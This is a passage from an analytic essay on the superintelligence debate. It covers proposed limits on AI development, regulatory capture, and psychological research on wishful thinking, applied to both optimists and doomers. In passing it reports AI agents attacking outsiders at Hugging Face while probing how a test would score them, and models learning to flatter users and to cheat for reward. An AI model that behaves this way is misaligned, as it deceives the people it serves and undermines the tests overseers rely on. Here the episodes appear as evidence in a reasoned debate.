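The limits may also be hard to end. The council can act only by consensus, so either country could apparently keep them in place after the other thought them unnecessary, and a country that was behind in AI might want to do so. Independent courts, a wider council or a date by which members had to renew the limits would all reduce this risk, though a renewal date would also make it easy for impatient governments to abandon the limits.

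Milder forms of restraint concentrate less power. A regulator that requires a company to wait or to let evaluators in does not decide what anyone may build, and does not need to know where every chip is. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy or the basic structure of society. A limit that a few leading laboratories agreed among themselves, with no government involved, would fit that principle poorly.

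### Rules that the companies propose

Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can absorb the expense of audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and is unlikely to be surprised by a rule its own staff helped write. Companies also have political influence in other ways. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose accord lets companies police themselves.

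A rule isn't necessarily bad because a company profits from it. Airlines, for example, benefit when passengers trust air-safety regulation. A better test is whom the rule would hold back. Requirements that apply only to frontier-scale training leave small firms alone, while a licence for all AI work would hurt them most. The draft treaty, from a nonprofit, would badly damage the business of every leading laboratory, so self-interest can't explain the whole movement for restraint.

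Speed limits and ceilings also affect competition differently. If every company must wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, a company that is four months ahead will probably stay about four months ahead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, saying that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial position or the American lead. A fixed ceiling on capability would let everyone else catch up with whoever had reached it, so a leading company that supported one would be agreeing to lose its lead. Altman and Brockman have proposed such a ceiling, but the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up anything until someone specifies how high the ceiling would be.

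## What the charge of wishful thinking shows

A belief can be true even if it comforts the person who holds it, just as a rule can be good even if a company profits from it. Yet each side in the dispute over superintelligence treats the other's wishes as a reason to distrust its conclusions. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much wishes affect forecasts, which psychologists have studied for more than seventy years.

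### Hope, optimism and long shots

Unlike wishful thinking, hope doesn't require believing that what one wants will happen. A patient can hope to recover while putting the chance at one in ten. A review published by the John Templeton Foundation (2020) distinguishes hope from optimism on the ground that only optimism implies confidence in success. Acting on a small chance doesn't require self-deception either. Someone who gives a treaty between the United States and China a 5% chance can sensibly campaign for it if it would do enough good.

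An estimate can also be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to wishes. People may underrate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, call this overoptimism, and count a forecast as wishful only if wanting the outcome caused the error. They treat wishful thinking as one form of motivated reasoning, the broader habit of reasoning toward conclusions one wants, which also affects beliefs about one's own talents or past conduct.

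They make an exception for outcomes that people can influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so the wish is a legitimate reason to expect a better result. This exception bears on the belief that the world can hold superintelligence back, because many people with that belief are trying to make it true, and a treaty is more likely if more voters and officials want one. Wanting superintelligence to be kind helps only if the wish changes what developers do.

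### What the experiments found

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. In studies of this effect, people usually rate their own risk against the average person's, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks should average out to the average risk, so a mean rating below zero looks like bias.

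Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain why people's ratings of their own risk can look optimistic even when nobody is mistaken. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew whether they would, and rated their risk on a scale where 0 is average. The 6% would circle +3, and the other 94% might circle −1, because their risk is only slightly below average. The mean would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1, or −0.76. The same distortion makes people look pessimistic about rare good events. Corrected figures for one of the studies, published as *Correction* (2017), show that participants thought they were more likely than others to own a home, which they considered common, but less likely to live past 90, which they considered rare. When Harris and colleagues controlled for these distortions in five studies, they found no remaining optimism.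 In two of the studies, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, a bias that would inflate fears of catastrophe. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* lists a successful 2020 replication of a related Weinstein study from 1984, with a weaker effect. The replication confirms the pattern in people's ratings but doesn't show that their wishes produce it.

Surveys have a similar problem, because they can show that people expect what they want without showing that the desire caused the expectation. Before the American election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* found a correlation of 0.43 between how desirable experts thought a development in office work was and how probable they thought it was. But people may come to favour what they already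 expect, or one piece of information may shape both attitudes. If the people who build AI are unusually hopeful about it, that may be because hopeful people chose the job.

Researchers have to create a wish to isolate its effect. In a 1951 experiment, children drew from packs in which one card in ten carried a picture. Almost half expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect in the same game. Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments and found that the effect depended on what researchers had asked participants.

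| Setting | What people gave | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Games of chance, 12 samples | A prediction | The odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance, 9 samples | A probability or level of confidence | Almost none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| More natural settings, 5 samples | A probability or level of confidence | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

The first row corresponds to roughly 60% of people predicting an outcome when they want it and 40% when they don't. Wanting an outcome evidently affects whether people predict it more than it affects the probability they give it.

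*People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, a newer paper, found the same split. Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students a film of a close basketball game and promised each a chocolate bar if one team, chosen by coin toss, won. They stopped the film with ten seconds left. Of the students asked who would win, 75.4% named their assigned team, compared with only 48.9% of those asked which team was *more likely* to win. Perhaps people feel freer to go on a hunch when asked for a prediction. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, 2022) extended the work on predictions to uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than chance, as uncertainty about superintelligence does.

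*Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) studied a stronger wish than the wish for a chocolate bar. It followed 386 American football fans through a 17-week season, paying them for accuracy and showing them their results. The fans predicted wins for their favourite teams 69% of the time, though those teams won only half their games. They got better at telling which games their team would win, but they were as biased after four months as after four weeks. So the bias from a strong wish can survive feedback and learning, although this study too measured predictions, where the bias is easiest to find.

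Fear may contribute more to wishful thinking than desire does. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants judged, for instance, whether a pattern that flashed on a screen leaned left or right, knowing that one of the two might bring an electric shock or cost them money. They identified the threatening pattern less accurately, especially when it was hard to make out. Increasing the reward for accuracy as much as 200-fold did not help in tasks where effort made little difference to accuracy. When people could study the pattern for longer, a larger reward did reduce the bias among those who took the extra time. When the pattern promised a gain instead of a loss, the wishful thinking disappeared and people leaned towards pessimism. *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder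 and Park) found that people need less evidence to predict an outcome they want, and also interpret the evidence as favouring it.

These experiments suggest that people are likely to think wishfully about superintelligence, because the prospect is frightening, the evidence is ambiguous and there is little chance to check. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they know that events will test their forecasts. That restraint is weak here, since an optimist who was wrong about extinction would never have to admit it, and a pessimist can say until superintelligence arrives that the test is still to come. However, judging flashing patterns is very different from forming a considered view about AI, and the results cannot show whether any one person's view is wishful. If about half the students in the basketball experiment would have picked their own team without any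 wish for it to win, then roughly two in three of those who predicted its victory would have done so without the offer of chocolate.

### Accusations in three directions

Yudkowsky and Soares make the charge against people who expect superintelligence to be kind, most directly in their purple whales analogy. They also answer the suspicion that they are gloomy by temperament in *Are you just pessimistic?* They describe themselves as much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war. They write that what matters is "the arguments themselves". If this description is accurate, general pessimism doesn't explain their view of AI, though an attachment to this one conclusion still might.

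The LessWrong post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* comes close to saying that it is wishful thinking to believe the world will stop, though it doesn't use that phrase. Its author thinks people want superintelligence to be as manageable as the crises of the last century, and that it "would be better for humanity if we stopped pretending" it is. The argument comes from game theory. States keep agreements partly because they will have to deal with one another again, so cheating now brings losses later. The first state to build superintelligence might never need to deal with anyone again, and nobody could be sure of catching it beforehand. A commenter replied that a state gains nothing by cheating if its system then destroys or disempowers everybody. The author granted that the prize would then be a lottery, but still doubted that anyone could verify a pause.

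The word "pretending" adds nothing to that exchange. A pause will fail if the argument is sound and could succeed if the commenter is right, whether or not its supporters have illusions.

Some critics also accuse people who believe in doom of doing so for bad reasons. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's methods are closer to "theology than science", because they reason at length about immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed and reach a conclusion about the end of the world. They complain that the pair did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, yet afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for this. Barnett and colleagues are criticizing the pair's use of evidence, not their motives.

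Goertzel thinks much of what Amodei and others say about the risks is reasonable, but he also thinks their sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. In his explanation, evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded impulses, life in large societies makes the two harder to reconcile, and people hide the conflict from themselves with a flattering story about their reasons. O'Sullivan similarly complains that talk of superintelligence makes technology leaders look indispensable.

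Goertzel's theory that people deceive themselves about their reasons may well be true, but he applies it to everyone, himself included. It therefore can't show that Amodei is wrong about pacing and that Goertzel, who leads a rival approach to building AI, is right.

### What it would take to test a prediction of doom

The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone can't be tested by building one and watching, and Barnett and colleagues accept this. They ask only that the theory behind the claim predict something about weaker systems. They think it most naturally predicts that people would by now have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone.

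S.K., a forum user who annotated the essay point by point, replies that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with murderous aims would gain nothing by acting on them. That is a fair answer. But if we would see good behaviour whether or not the theory is true, then good behaviour by today's models doesn't support the theory, and misbehaviour may support it only a little.

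Suppose someone gives even odds to the theory that present training methods produce dangerous aims. They think there is a 90% chance of seeing AI agents attack outsiders by a certain date if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. An attack should then raise their confidence from 50% to 60%, and the absence of one should lower it to 20%. Anyone who would not have lowered their estimate after a year without attacks should not raise it after an attack. Carlsmith applied this rule to the Bing chatbot and its better-behaved successors, and it applies to optimists too. A person who takes millions of pleasant conversations as evidence of good values has to count the attack on Hugging Face as evidence against them.

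S.K. also points to a part of the theory that does make predictions about current systems, the claim that training instils a stand-in for what developers want. For example, a model that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them, and developers have seen this happen. But Barnett and colleagues expect it too, so it doesn't favour either view.

The forecast that superintelligence will turn out well is no easier to test in advance, since it is also a claim about a being that nobody has observed. If such claims are theology, then the optimistic forecast is theology as much as the pessimistic one.

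### A bad source and a false belief

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain, but the motive doesn't affect the weather. Likewise, if AI's being safe would make an executive's fortune and end a campaigner's career, either of them could still be right about the risk.

How someone came to a belief matters when we are asked to take their word for it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. If an umbrella seller forecasts rain every morning, customers learn nothing from the forecast and should still put the chance of rain at 30%. If the seller forecasts rain on 90% of wet days but also on 45% of dry ones, a forecast of rain should raise their estimate to about 46%. The more a person's view depends on the facts, the stronger it is as evidence. In philosophy, a debunking argument is an argument that a person would have held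 the same belief whatever the facts were.

A successful debunking argument removes a person's opinion from the evidence, but it doesn't support the opposite opinion. Customers who discover that the seller always predicts rain should return to their original estimate of a 30% chance of rain, not conclude that the day will be dry. Similarly, showing that someone expects a kind superintelligence only because they long for one gives no reason to expect an unkind one. Showing that someone predicts doom out of vanity also gives no reason to think the danger is smaller.

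The charge also doesn't weaken any argument that other people can check for themselves. Readers don't need to trust Bostrom to check the algebra of his launch model, or Belrose and Pope to see the flaw in counting goals. The charge is strongest against bare estimates, such as an expert's hunch that the risk is 10% or 50%. It also gave some reason to doubt Amodei's report that AI progress had sped up, but his motives mattered much less after METR found a speed-up in Anthropic's internal data.

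### Motives on both sides

Consistency is the difficulty for anyone who wants to use motives to decide between the camps, because nearly every motive can pull either way.

| Motive | How it could favour optimism | How it could favour alarm or restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, shares and sales depend on continued development | Warnings sell books, attract donations and make products sound powerful, and rules can hold back rivals |
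| Fear of death | Superintelligence might cure ageing | Superintelligence might kill everyone |
| Status | Its builders might be remembered for the greatest of inventions | Its critics might be remembered for seeing the danger first |
| Prior commitment | Some people have spent their careers building AI | Some have spent decades warning about it |

These are possible motives, and listing them doesn't show that anyone has them. One person can also have several of them. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and asks the industry to slow down, so a critic can explain anything he says by one interest or another. A critic who discounts high estimates of risk because alarm attracts attention should also discount low ones from people whose pay depends on AI.

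Fear of death affects the two sides somewhat less equally than the table suggests. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people under threat tended to see the reassuring answer. It is reassuring to believe that superintelligence will be kind, that it is far off, or that governments will stop it, but not that it will come soon and kill everyone. Wishful thinking in the strict sense therefore explains the first three beliefs more naturally than the fourth, and those who want to explain alarm by motives have to appeal to pride, money or loyalty to an old position. However, people sometimes expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment, which could make anyone too gloomy.

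### Three tests for a suspect belief

Nobody can reliably read another person's motives, so it is more useful to ask how evidence affects a belief. Three questions help here. What observation would change the believer's mind? What evidence supports the belief independently of the people who want it to be true? Do people who wish the opposite still accept it? A belief that passes these tests is unlikely to rest on a wish alone, though one that fails all three could still be true by luck.

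The optimists' central claim is that superintelligence will turn out well if development continues roughly as it is. The corresponding claim among advocates of restraint is that governments can hold superintelligence back long enough to make it safer, and critics find this the most fanciful part of the case for restraint.

Barnett and colleagues say that specific evidence of AIs hiding malicious aims would change their minds. In November 2025 they also forecast that future dangers would most plausibly be ones with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating for reward. The attack on Hugging Face the following July supports their forecast about the kind of danger, since the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. But Barnett and colleagues don't specify in their essay how serious such an episode would have to be before they gave up on correcting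 faults as they appear. Without a threshold, they could reconcile any number of incidents with their view, as they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

Scher and colleagues named developments that would undermine their plan, and one of them, AI that does much of the research itself, may be close. An advocate who believed in chip limits in 2025 should be less confident in them now, and should ask why if they aren't. Anyone who responds to every failed negotiation by saying that the next warning shot will persuade governments should also ask why their confidence hasn't fallen.

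METR and AISI, neither of which sells AI models, have provided independent evidence by testing what the companies' systems do. Their findings are mixed, and they concern systems that people can still switch off. The optimists' claim about superintelligence itself is supported only by extrapolation from such systems. Advocates of restraint can point to the history of arms control, which nobody wrote to support a campaign about AI. That history supports a delay of some years much better than a halt that lasts until the problem is solved.

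One test for wishful thinking is whether people hold beliefs that go against their wishes. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* would welcome a world in which pauses worked, yet rejects the idea that they can. That is some evidence against the claim that governments can hold superintelligence back. But wolajacy, who opposes a pause, fears that it would become permanent, which assumes that restraint might last. So the belief that restraint could work is not confined to people who want it.

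Opinion is more divided on the optimists' claim. Byrnes and Carlsmith work on the dangers of AI, a subject that would matter less if the optimists were right. Yet both accept part of the optimists' case about present models, though neither accepts that the same methods will make a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids destroying itself, so they have good reason to want the optimists to be right, yet they reject the claim outright.
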